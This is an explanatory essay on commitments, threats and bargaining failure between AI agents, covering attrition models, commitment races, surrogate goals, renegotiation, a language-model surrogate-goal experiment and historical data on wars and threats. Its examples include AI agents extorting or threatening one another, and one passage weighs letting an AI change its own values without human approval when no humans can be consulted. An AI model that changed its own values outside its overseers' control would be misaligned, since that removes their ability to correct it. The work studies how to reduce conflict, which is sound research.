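People seem to use commitments more gently than theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) ran an experiment in which the responder in an ultimatum game could commit in advance to rejecting low offers. This gives the responder the same incentives as the proposer in the ordinary game. Responders took advantage of it, but less than predicted, and they asked for less than proposers usually do. A trained agent may not show the same restraint.

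### Waiting for the other side to give in

Many negotiations have no fixed end, so two firm parties can keep talking while the deal loses value. Abreu and Gul (2000) modelled this standoff in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Each of two players may, with a small probability *z*, be obstinate, meaning that it demands a fixed share and never accepts less. An ordinary player can pretend to be obstinate, but once it drops the pretence, it reveals that it is not obstinate and concedes. The result is a war of attrition, in which each player holds out, hoping the other will give in first.

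An ordinary player can't plan to concede at a known moment, because the other would simply wait for it. It concedes at random, at a rate that makes the other player indifferent between waiting and conceding. Suppose the players demand shares *α*₁ and *α*₂, which add up to more than 1, and player 2 discounts the future at a rate *ρ*₂. By waiting a moment longer, player 2 delays the share 1 − *α*₁ that it could have by conceding now. It also gets a chance that player 1 will concede first, which would be worth an extra *α*₁ + *α*₂ − 1. Those balance when player 1's concession rate is

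*λ*₁ = *ρ*₂(1 − *α*₁)/(*α*₁ + *α*₂ − 1)

Suppose both players demand 60 percent and the deal loses 1 percent of its value per day. Each then concedes at a rate of 2 percent per day, and one of them gives in after 25 days on average. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives the formula for their expected payoffs. Here, an ordinary player expects 40 percent, the same as it would get by conceding at the start. Together the two expect 80 percent of the deal's original value, and delay destroys the other 20 percent. Their demands also overlap by 20 percent, so the expected loss equals the whole amount they are fighting over.

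The ordinary player's expected share stays at 40 percent whatever the probability *z*. If obstinate players are rarer, an ordinary player has to hold out for longer before the other can be sure that it is obstinate, up to 230 days if *z* is one in a hundred and up to 345 if it is one in a thousand. The risk that the two never agree is *z*², the chance that both are obstinate.

Abreu and Gul nevertheless found that delay disappears as obstinate players become extremely rare. This is consistent with the 20 percent loss, which requires evenly matched players. Suppose the players are equally patient and *z* is one in a thousand, but one player demands 55 percent while the other still demands 60. In equilibrium the modest player concedes at the faster rate, so if it keeps holding out, its opponent is convinced sooner that it is obstinate. The greedier player therefore has to give in at the very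 start with a probability of about 54 percent, by Levin's formula. The modest player expects 48 percent of the pie, compared with 40 if it had also demanded 60, and the total loss falls to 7 percent. If *z* is one in a billion, the greedier player gives in immediately with a probability of 90 percent, and the loss is 1.5 percent.

So players who can choose among many demands have a reason to move towards reasonable ones, which makes delay vanish. A developer that fixes its agent's demand at 60 percent removes that choice. If copies of the agent then act for two equally patient owners, they are evenly matched and the loss stays at 20 percent.

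Evidence from people supports part of the theory. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the model in the laboratory with obstinate players included. Their subjects imitated the obstinate players, as predicted. But Wolitzky notes that in records of real bargaining, from union contracts to eBay offers, researchers find more compromise than a war of attrition allows and rarely see one side concede completely. People who split the difference avoid part of the 20 percent loss, but a hard-line agent can't do this because it is unwilling to move from its demand.

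### The race to commit

In the Chicken example, an agent that proves it will stand firm before the other has committed leaves the other a choice between 2 for yielding and −10 for standing firm too. The other does better by yielding, so the first agent gets 8. Each side therefore wants to commit first, which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called the commitment races problem in 2019. An agent that stops to think, or to find out what the other side wants, may discover that the other has already committed, so both sides have a reason to commit before they understand the situation.

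Two agents that each fear committing second may rush even if neither wants a conflict, and rushing makes collisions more likely when announcements take time to arrive. Suppose each agent commits at a random moment within one minute, and its announcement takes one second to reach the other. Both will commit before hearing from each other about 3 percent of the time. If they instead commit at random moments within the first two seconds, this happens 75 percent of the time.

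Parties can also race to commit to threats. Jesse Clifton, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, treats commitments to carry out threats as a form of Chicken. Two parties can each commit to punishing the other unless it gives up a contested prize, and if both do, both are punished. Adopting a policy of never yielding to threats is one way to enter this contest, and an agent that does so runs the same risk as Schelling's two letter-writers, who may both sign before either letter arrives.

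*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes the race more generally. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, bargain over a resource, such as computing power or the terms of a legal settlement. Beforehand, each prepares a program that sets its demands and its response if the talks fail. Bargaining begins once each knows which program the other has committed to. It ends when they agree or lock in incompatible demands, such as 50 percent for Alice and 70 percent for Bob. If the talks fail this way, each follows its program's response to failure, such as walking away or starting a conflict.

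Most of the strategy takes place beforehand. An agent can commit itself in steps, for instance by promising never to accept less than half and leaving the rest open. It can prepare by thinking or by improving its ability to make commitments that others can check. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Alice might close a channel if she wants time to develop a better program and Bob could use that time to commit to a high demand. He gains by this only if she hears of it and gives way, so closing the channel makes his early commitment pointless. DiGiovanni points out that this is risky because Bob might do the same, and then neither would know what the other had committed to.

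The model does not require the agents to reach an equilibrium, in which each agent's plan is the best reply to what the other really does. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that agents' beliefs about each other are accurate before bargaining starts. In the mixed equilibrium of the Chicken example, each agent correctly believes that the other stands firm 20 percent of the time. If each instead puts the chance at 10 percent, standing firm seems to be worth 6.2 and yielding 4.7. It is then sensible for each to stand firm given what it believes, and the collision is certain.

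Nobody knows how often AI agents would make such mistakes, and the model contains no numbers. It also leaves out several things that could help or hurt. In the model, all commitments are fully credible and neither agent has private information. Only two agents meet at a time, so neither gains a reputation that would discourage others. The model also omits the choices of human developers. Developers who decide over months whether to train an agent to be firm have more time to consult each other than the agents will have.

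### Could capable agents avoid the collision?

Agents able to make binding commitments should also be able to make careful ones. Instead of "I will take 80 percent or fight", an agent could commit to "I will fight unless you accept an even split", or to lowering its demand if the two demands clash. DiGiovanni's programs allow this, and his example is one that demands everything if it can prove that the other agent's program would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. Two capable agents that both prefer a deal to a fight seem, at first, to have no reason to leave out such conditions.

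Clifton has worked out when a conditional commitment is better for both sides than an outright contest. In the Chicken example, each agent expects 4.4 from the mixed equilibrium, so both do better with a commitment to any split that gives each of them more than 4.4. But many splits meet that condition. If one agent commits to 5.5 for itself and 4.5 for the other, and the other commits to the reverse, they end up in conflict over a difference of 1. A procedure with several rounds of offers would be less likely to fail than a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, but the agents would still have to agree on the procedure.

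An agent that tries to avoid a clash can be exploited. Suppose Bob reads Alice's program before choosing his own. Alice can add a clause that demands more from anyone who looks first, since someone who looks will probably adapt. Bob might instead write a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands conflict, but Alice can also demand more from any program that does this. In both cases Bob avoids the clash by accepting a worse deal. He may therefore prefer to commit without looking, and Alice may prefer to do so for the same reason.

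Two exact copies of an agent could avoid this. If Alice knows that Bob reasons exactly as she does, she can assume he will make the same choice, so a fair demand is better for her than a greedy one. Some people expect highly capable agents to think alike and avoid the conflict in the same way, but this is less plausible for agents from different developers. Even if they accept the same theory of rational choice, they may have different evidence, describe the problem differently or take different shortcuts. Alice also can't safely infer Bob's choice from his record, because he may have made his earlier decisions when less was at stake and changed his views since.

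Renegotiation clauses and surrogate goals are attempts to limit the damage without rewarding the other side for being greedy. Without such measures, whether an agent commits blindly depends on how likely it thinks a collision is. In the Chicken example, if Bob expects only 2 from being careful because Alice will take advantage of him, he does better to stand firm without looking when he thinks the chance that she is also firm is below one in three. If each side would lose 100 in a collision, the chance has to be below one in eighteen. Larger potential losses therefore make agents more cautious here too, but they don't protect agents that misjudge each other. If both put the chance at 3 percent, both will stand firm and each will lose 100.

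## The case for staying firm while limiting the damage

Some researchers think agents have more options than yielding or accepting destruction. They accept that a target that always yields invites threats and that two firm agents can ruin each other. Their proposals keep agents mostly firm but change what happens after a refusal, so that less is lost when firmness fails to deter a threat.

### Refusing some of the time

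Suppose two players of the ultimatum game have 10 to split, and the responder considers 5 fair. If it rejects everything below 5, a proposer who insists on offering 4 costs them the whole 10. If it accepts everything, proposers will offer very little. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggested accepting a low offer *q* with probability

*p* = (5/(10 − *q*))¹·⁰¹

The responder then accepts an offer of 4 slightly less than five times in six. The proposer keeps 6 when the responder accepts, so it averages just under 5, compared with 5 from an even split. With an exponent of 1, every low offer would bring the proposer exactly 5, and the extra hundredth in the exponent makes the fair offer its best one. Refusals destroy the 10 about one time in six, so the expected joint loss is about 1.7, compared with 10 under flat refusal.

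The loss rises to 2.9 if the proposer offers 3 and to 4.5 if it offers 1. It is close to zero when the two sides nearly agree. If the proposer sincerely believes that 4.99 is fair, flat refusal leaves both with nothing, while under Yudkowsky's rule they lose about 0.02 on average.

The principle is older than the formula. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) advised accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one. He asked readers whether anyone had said this before, and one suggested Schelling but gave no chapter. The wording "slightly less than 5/6" comes from a science-fiction text by Yudkowsky in which the amount being split is 12, and *Probabilistic Negotiation* changes the amount to 10.

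A proposer can use the same idea against a hard-line responder. If a robot rejects everything below 9, the proposer can choose to offer 9 in no more than 55 percent of games. The robot then averages at most 4.95, so its owner would have done better with one that accepted 5.

One weakness of the rule, as Yudkowsky warned, is that a refusal has to leave the proposer worse off after counting its other opportunities. A proposer that can make the same offer to others will soon find one who accepts, and those others may include copies of the agent.

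The penalty is also so small that a few more lenient responders can cancel it. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 3 out of 10 with probability 0.7, which earns the proposer 4.9 on average, slightly less than the 5 from an even split. If more than one responder in 14 instead accepts with probability 0.9, which earns the proposer 6.3, the proposer does better by offering everybody 3. Refusing low offers more often would prevent this, and people do refuse more often. In one set of results that Yudkowsky cites, they accepted 3 out of 10 only 45 percent of the time, so the proposer averaged 3.15, compared with 4.80 from an even split.

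Yudkowsky's 2013 principle rules out giving in to blackmail, but similar arithmetic applies to threats. In the opening illustration, an agent that refuses 57 percent of threats, just enough to make them unprofitable, would cut the expected loss from executed threats to about 17 per threat that still arrives, down from 30. To choose that rate, its owner must know roughly what threats cost the threatener. Against an automated blackmailer with tiny costs, the agent would have to refuse nearly every threat, so refusing at the rate that makes threats unprofitable would save almost nothing.

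### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a different remedy in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann, a former CLR researcher, named the idea a "surrogate goal" in 2017.

In Baumann's example in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She therefore gives herself a new goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If she cares about this enough, Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

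David's purchasing agent could treat ScamCo burning its own money in the same way. ScamCo would threaten to burn as much as the rumours would have cost it, and the agent would be exactly as likely to pay as before. If the agent refused and ScamCo went ahead, David would lose nothing.

A surrogate goal removes the harm to the target, *d*, but leaves the threatener's loss, *k*. In the opening illustration, the expected loss per refused threat falls from 0.6 × (40 + 10) = 30 to 0.6 × 10 = 6. If *d* were 400, it would fall from 246 to the same 6. Refusal also becomes easier to justify for the two parties together, since it has to deter about 86 percent of threats rather than 97 percent.

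Baumann suggested that even *k* need not be wasted if the owner chooses a surrogate goal whose violation does some good. ScamCo would then have to threaten, for example, to give its money to a food bank. The agent would have to oppose donations made as threats but welcome all others. Baumann thought this version particularly brittle.

An ordinary surrogate goal also needs careful design:

- It should concern something rare, or the agent will waste effort on it when nobody is making threats.
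- It has to be separate from what the owner really cares about. "Prevent murder" would not protect Alice, because a death threat would violate both goals.
- The imagined harm should have no upper limit. A threatener who wants to raise the stakes can then make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

If an agent is equally likely to yield to both kinds of threat, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to yield to the original threat, but this is impossible if the agent never yields to either. Its owner must then hope that threateners choose the harmless threat, or let the agent give in to that threat occasionally.

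### What to do when bargaining fails

In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals to "safe Pareto improvements", changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would have gone. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives the example of a simulated war. Two agents make the same demands they would have made anyway, but if the talks fail, they simulate the war and abide by its result. They don't have to agree on what is fair.

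They do have to agree on the simulation, though, and each may insist on a version that favours itself. DiGiovanni and co-authors addressed this problem in 2024 with renegotiation strategies, which work as follows:

1. Each agent submits a program containing its usual demands and a list of outcomes it would accept in place of a conflict. The list can depend on the other agent's program.
2. The programs bargain as usual. If they reach a deal, it stands.
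3. If they would end in conflict, they look for outcomes that appear on both lists and choose one that cannot be improved for either side without hurting the other. If the lists have nothing in common, the conflict goes ahead.

Two greedy lists might not overlap. In the Chicken example, where an agent that yields to a firm opponent gets 2, Alice might list only outcomes that give her 8, and Bob might do the same. The authors propose that each agent add outcomes that give the other no more than the worst it could get from any efficient deal, here 2. Alice adds every outcome in which Bob gets 2 and she gets at least 2, and Bob adds the reverse. Both lists now include the outcome in which each gets 2. If a collision would have left each agent with −100, the deadweight loss falls from 210 to 6.

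This guarantees each agent at least as much as it would get by conceding completely, but no more, because a more generous list can be exploited. If Alice also listed an even split, Bob could remove every outcome worse for him than the even split from his own list, and she would lose her chance of getting 8. A hard-line agent can use such a strategy without lowering its demands, since the fallback gives its opponent no more than it would get by surrendering.

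The proof assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs and can make binding conditional commitments. They must also be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to programs it didn't face. Each agent must choose its program independently and believe that the other won't punish it for lengthening its list.

The guarantee is provisional even in theory. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the assumption of independent choice may be unnecessary, but he treats the assumption about punishment as an open question. He also writes that the published algorithm needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, so an opponent could bargain harder and still receive it.

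### Surrogate goals in language models

Nobody had tested surrogate goals experimentally, as far as Oesterheld and colleagues knew, before they published their results in April 2026. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios like David's, which they filtered and corrected by hand. Each scenario came with three alternative threats:

- a default threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements against the target's business;
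- a surrogate threat, in which the threatener would burn the same amount of its own money;
- a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

The model had to decide whether the target should give in. The researchers collected 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it would.

Early trials had two problems. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which made the task trivial because they already treated default and surrogate threats alike. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to default ones. The researchers suspected that the models' training text contains few pointless threats. If a character in a story threatens to bake nine very salty loaves, the target usually has a reason to mind.

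The researchers therefore rewrote the instructions to tell the models to ignore silly threats and give in to credible ones whose harm would be overwhelming, so the experiment can't show how often a model would yield without such instructions.

They compared four ways of giving a model the surrogate goal:

- *Prompting.* The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning.* Further training on sample answers teaches the model to respond to a surrogate threat as it would to the default one.
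- *Three steps.* The model first checks whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites it as the matching default threat, and then responds to the rewritten version.
- *Three steps with trained translation.* This works in the same way, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three steps take place in separate conversations, so the model that makes the decision never learns that the real threat was harmless. Knowing this might have made it less willing to yield.

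The researchers scored each method by comparing how often the model yielded to surrogate threats with how often it had originally yielded to default ones. They squared the difference in each scenario and averaged the results. An average of 0.001 would correspond to a gap of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning did best, the three-step method was a close second, and prompting was much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to default threats essentially unchanged and did not make models more likely to yield to pointless ones. Prompting did poorly on default threats and had inconsistent effects on pointless ones.

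The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios, money might burn although nobody was making a threat, and the researchers checked whether the surrogate goal changed what the model did. Their rough estimates of the change were:

| Method | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | a little over 5% |
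| Fine-tuning | about 9% |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | over 10% |

On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect. Prompting made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus score much worse, apparently because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4's scores on these tests held up, but it refused far more often when the researchers asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality.

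The models were old when the results appeared. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024 and used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step method produced answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may find the task easier, or they may recognise that a threat has been rewritten.

The experiment also tested only the target. Every scenario specified which threat had been made, so no threatener had to choose between the default threat and the surrogate. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

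### Would threateners go along with it?

A threatener will switch to the harmless threat only if it believes the agent cares about that threat. But once threats are aimed at burning money, David has a strong reason to tell his agent to ignore them. ScamCo can foresee this and may go back to rumours. An agent such as Alice has a similar temptation, because she could add a second surrogate goal to protect her platinum sphere. Yudkowsky, who had independently considered a similar idea, thought this problem made it fail. Baumann replied that Alice could also care about keeping her new goals, but admitted it was unclear how to build in such a commitment.

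Baumann expected AI systems to establish credibility more easily than people. A threatener might run a faithful simulation of the agent, and a developer could include the surrogate goal from the start instead of announcing a suspicious change later. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify only afterwards. For some cases, they found efficient ways to determine whether such an improvement exists, but they showed that the problem is computationally hard in others.

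If Bob doesn't believe in Alice's surrogate goal, she is no worse off than before, because she still responds to death threats as she always did. This is no longer true if she has made herself less likely to yield to death threats in order to steer Bob towards threatening the sphere. If Bob ignored the sphere, he would then meet more refusals and carry out more of his original threats.

Some threateners will ignore the surrogate even if they believe in it. A rival who gains customers when David loses them, for example, gets nothing from burning money. If a share *s* of refused threats still targets the original goal, the expected loss per refused threat in the illustration is 6 + 24*s*. If half do, the expected loss is 18, still well below 30.

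### Do cheaper refusals invite more threats?

A surrogate goal can make threats more attractive. For example, spreading false rumours about a restaurant may be illegal, while making a platinum sphere is not. Baumann wanted surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", meaning that they make threats neither more nor less attractive. This is difficult because both sides may be unsure exactly how the two threats compare. In *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), Baumann modelled a threatener that privately knows what it would lose by carrying out each threat, including any damage to its reputation.

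Suppose a threat against the original goal and a threat against the surrogate goal each cost the threatener either 5 or 15 to carry out, with equal probability and independently of each other. The other numbers are the same as in the opening illustration. If the agent refuses 60 percent of the time, a threat is worth making only when it costs 5 to carry out. Adding a surrogate goal raises the share of threateners who can make such a threat from half to three-quarters, because only one of the two threats has to cost 5. A third of the threats made still target the original goal, because for those threateners a threat against the surrogate would cost 15.

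The owner still gains because its expected harm falls from 7.2 to 3.6, while its average payments to threateners rise from 2 to 3 per opportunity. To address the extra threats, Baumann proposes a surrogate whose cost to the threatener rises and falls with that of the original threat. A simple version is burning the amount that the advertisements would have cost, although this ignores legal risk and reputation.

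Reducing the damage from conflict may also make the agents themselves more demanding. In the Chicken example with a payoff of −10 for a collision, each agent stands firm 20 percent of the time. If renegotiation guarantees both agents a payoff of 2 after a collision, standing firm is never worse than yielding and is better whenever the other agent yields. Agents that take the guarantee into account will therefore both stand firm every time.

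| | Games that end in a collision | Joint loss per collision | Average joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No renegotiation | 4% | 30 | 1.2 |
| Renegotiation, demands unchanged | 4% | 6 | 0.24 |
| Renegotiation, demands adjusted | 100% | 6 | 6 |

Renegotiation removes four-fifths of the loss if the agents keep their demands unchanged, but if they adjust their demands, the loss is five times what it would have been without any safeguard. The benefit therefore depends on agents bargaining as if conflict were as damaging as before.

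DiGiovanni discusses two ways to define this requirement. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme. Under *foreknowledge independence*, its demands must also be the same as if it had known in advance that the counterpart would stay out. Suppose an agent demands 60 percent from everyone because it expects most counterparts to join, but would have demanded 50 percent from a particular counterpart if it had known that counterpart would stay out. This agent meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers have not settled which condition counterparts would insist on.

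The order of decisions matters for the same reason. An owner who chooses a hard-line policy while planning to add a surrogate goal later has little to fear from executed threats, and may make the policy too firm. If the agent gets the surrogate goal first and then sets its own policy, it cares whether the threats it faces are carried out.

### Incentives to adopt

An owner can adopt a surrogate goal without anyone else's cooperation, and a threatener-neutral one leaves nobody worse off. A commitment never to give in hurts threateners, so they may punish owners who make one to discourage others from doing the same. Baumann noted that this punishment would target what the owner really cares about. He suggested introducing the surrogate goal before any tougher measures, so that punishment, like threats, would target the surrogate goal instead.

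Renegotiation requires both sides to take part, and a hasty commitment can rule it out. A hard-line agent instructed to reject every alternative to its original demand would also have to reject a fallback that left it no worse off. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule against an AI ever changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed the people who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal to protect itself. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans.

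DiGiovanni expects capable AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability. CLR plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out these improvements, including when a user asks for one.

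## How often a refusal ends in breakdown or a carried-out threat

In the opening illustration, threateners carry out 60 percent of the threats a target refuses. If they carry out only 20 percent, firmness is the better policy for the owner even when it deters nobody. Some economists and political scientists have investigated the true figure by modelling when rational parties end up fighting, and others by counting how real threats, strikes and negotiations ended.

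### Why costly fights happen at all

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. Suppose two states are in dispute over $100. War costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. It is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. Because both sides lose something by fighting, a range of such deals nearly always exists. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from such a deal, as well as why both thought the war worth fighting.

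Fearon finds two convincing explanations for war. The first is that each side has private information about its army and its willingness to suffer, and a reason to misstate it. The two sides could avoid a war by telling each other what they know, but a state that seems readier to fight gets a better deal. Fearon proves that in his model words alone don't reduce the risk of war. A state will announce whatever makes the other side demand the least, so the other side learns nothing useful from the announcement.

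In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders gave the warning little weight because they expected Russia to say this whether or not it would fight. Their secretary of state had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia could have made its warning credible by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising its army. But mobilising is convincing largely because it makes war more likely, so it can cause the war it was meant to prevent.

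Sometimes a state would weaken itself by telling the truth. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance. Japan had much better intelligence and a good plan of attack. It couldn't prove this to the Russians without giving away the plan, and they would have had no reason to believe a claim without proof.

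Fearon admits that the evidence on secrets about military strength is thin. If such secrets often mattered, leaders would sometimes infer from an opponent's stubbornness that the opponent was stronger than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case. Leaders do often revise their view of how willing the other side is to fight, and a reputation for refusing depends on this kind of learning.

The second answer is that states may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Suppose two states dispute an income of 1 per year, and each values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. The income stream is then worth 10. One state is in decline and would win a war today with probability 0.7, but only with probability 0.4 from next year on. A war would cost it 3.

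If the declining state attacks now, it expects 7 − 3 = 4. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most all of this year's income, and will then leave it only 0.1 per year, because the declining state could no longer get more than that by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, so the declining state attacks. Both sides would prefer an even split for ever, which is worth 5 to each, but the rising state can't bind itself to honour the split once it is stronger.

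A hard-line policy could prevent this war. Fearon notes that if the declining state could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, it would not need to attack today. In the example, this commitment works if a war would cost the rising state more than 1.

Fearon also considers whether wars happen because the thing in dispute is indivisible, such as the Spanish throne. He finds this explanation weaker, since states can usually pay each other or trade one issue against another. But a hard-line agent can make a divisible issue indivisible, because it treats any split that gives it less than it demands as a refusal.

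### Making a demand without knowing the other side's limit

Fearon's model can also tell us how much risk a rational threatener will run. Side A makes a demand, which side B either accepts or fights. Take a stake of 100 of which a war would give each side 50 on average, before costs. Fighting costs A 10. A doesn't know what it would cost B, and considers every figure from 0 to 40 equally likely. (The numbers are an illustration, but the method is Fearon's.)

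If A demands 50 + *y*, B fights when its own cost is below *y*, which happens with probability *y*/40. A therefore expects

(1 − *y*/40)(50 + *y*) + (*y*/40)(50 − 10) = 50 + 0.75*y* − 0.025*y*²

A's expected payoff is highest when *y* is 15. A then demands 65, and B fights 37.5 percent of the time. This demand gives A 55.6 on average, compared with 50 from a demand that carries no risk. B fights only when its cost of fighting is below 15, so in a war A loses 10 and B loses 7.5 on average. The expected joint loss is 0.375 × 17.5, or about 6.6 percent of the stake. A would run no risk only if its cost of fighting were 40 or more.

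In this model, B fights only when giving in would be worse for it. Suppose instead that a share *h* of the Bs are hard-liners that refuse any demand above 50, however much they would lose in a war, and that A can't tell which kind it faces. A's best demand above 50 is still 65, because hard-liners refuse 51 as readily as 65. Compared with settling for 50, A gains 5.625 on average by demanding 65 from an ordinary B and loses 10 by demanding it from a hard-liner, so A settles for 50 once *h* exceeds 0.36.

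| Share of hard-liners | A's demand | Chance of fighting | Average joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 37.5% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 65 | 44% | 8.9% |
| 20% | 65 | 50% | 11% |
| 35% | 65 | 59% | 15% |
| 40% | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A few hard-liners therefore raise the loss, but it disappears once there are enough of them to reach the threshold. Below the threshold, each hard-liner loses 20 on average, compared with about 12 for an ordinary B, and the ordinary Bs face the same demand as before.

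The threshold depends heavily on how much A loses by fighting. If A loses 20, it stops making the demand once 11 percent of its opponents are hard-liners. If A loses only 2, it continues until about 82 percent are. Just before that point, 90 percent of its demands lead to a fight, and the average loss is 19 percent of the stake.

The loss also disappears only because these hard-liners still settle for what a war would give them. A would accept as little as 40 to avoid losing 10 in a fight, so an opponent that insists on leaving it 35 gets a war every time. A must also be free to adjust its demand. If A's agent insists on 65 whatever the odds, each extra hard-liner among the Bs increases the loss, which averages 30 percent once all the Bs are firm.

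Better knowledge can reduce the risk of disaster even when nobody shares it. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models two parties that escalate until one concedes or a disaster strikes at a random point and leaves both with nothing. Whoever concedes first gets 1, and the other gets 1 plus a benefit from winning. Each party has only a private estimate of its own benefit.

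Suppose that these estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By the formula, disaster then comes before either side gives in in about 13 percent of confrontations. If the parties know their own stakes so vaguely that their estimates run only from 0.25 to 0.75, this rises to about 16 percent. Better knowledge of the stakes makes disaster less likely because a confrontation ends as soon as either side gives in. A party that learns it has little to gain drops out early, and this outweighs the greater persistence of a party that learns it has a lot to gain. Higher stakes make disaster more likely. With estimates spread between 0 and 2, it comes first about 21 percent of the time.

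A hard-line agent can't contribute to this effect, because it holds out no matter how little its owner has to gain. Sorokin and Winter include players that never concede, but only as a technical device to select one equilibrium, and they let the share of such players shrink to zero.

### Deals that private information prevents

Trade can fail for similar reasons. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every mutually beneficial sale if the buyer and the seller each know privately what the good is worth to them and it is uncertain whether a deal would benefit both. The theorem assumes that both take part voluntarily, that they misstate their values when doing so benefits them, and that no outsider subsidizes the sale.

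The standard example is a double auction that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed in the same year. The buyer's value *v* and the seller's value *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Both write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Each side shades its price to try to get a better deal. In the usual equilibrium the buyer writes 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller 2*c*/3 + 1/4, so they trade only when the good is worth at least 1/4 more to the buyer than to the seller.

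A sale would benefit both buyer and seller in half of all pairs, but only 9/32 of pairs (28 percent) trade, so 44 percent of the worthwhile deals fail. These are the deals worth least, so only about 16 percent of the possible gains are lost. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure would do better in this example.

Pairs do worse than this when one side bargains firmly. Suppose the buyer's agent names one price and never moves. Its best price is half of what the good is worth to the buyer, and the seller accepts if the good is worth less than that price to the seller. Then 25 percent of pairs trade, and 25 percent of the possible gains are lost. The buyer's average gain still rises from 0.070 to 0.083, while the seller's falls from 0.070 to 0.042.

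If the seller names the only price instead, its best price is halfway between its own value and 1. If each side's agent insists on the price that would be best if the other side gave way, the buyer's agent never pays more than 0.5 and the seller's never accepts less than 0.5. They trade only when the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's is 0. Otherwise the whole gain from trade is lost, even though each policy would be profitable against a side that gave way.

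### Military threats

Real threats are harder to count than hypothetical ones. Estimating *e*, the chance that a refusal ends in harm, requires knowing how many threats the targets refused and how many of those the threateners carried out. In the remaining cases, the threatener was bluffing or had a change of mind. Most records cover refusals well but have poor information about what happened next.

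*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and backed the demand with a threat of force. It excludes threats made during a war, demands on rebels or terrorists, and cases in which a state simply seized what it wanted. The target met the demand in full in 87 cases.

| Kind of threat | Number | Target complied in full |
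|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41% |
| With a show of force, such as mobilising troops | 162 | 50% |
| Without a show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Threatener spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Threatener did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Nuclear state against a non-nuclear one | 33 | 18% |
| All other pairs | 177 | 46% |

Targets therefore refused at least part of the demand in 59 percent of cases. Some of them made partial concessions, which a hard-line agent would not. The 59 percent figure is an estimate of *r*, the chance of refusal, and is little help in estimating *e*. Sechser recorded whether the threatener used force and whether the target suffered 100 or more deaths, but he doesn't report in his article how many refusals led to either.

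Refusals can end very differently. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the United States and its allies drove its forces out. Iran refused in 1979 to release the hostages from the American embassy and held them until 1981, by which time the American threat of force had faded.

Harm that follows a refusal isn't always caused by the refusal. Austria made its demands on Serbia in July 1914 hoping Serbia would reject them. Some scholars believe that the United States would have invaded Iraq in 2003 whatever Iraq replied. A target in that position can't save itself by yielding. Sechser kept such cases because a demand's insincerity may be obvious only in hindsight, but anyone estimating the harm caused by refusing would have to exclude them.

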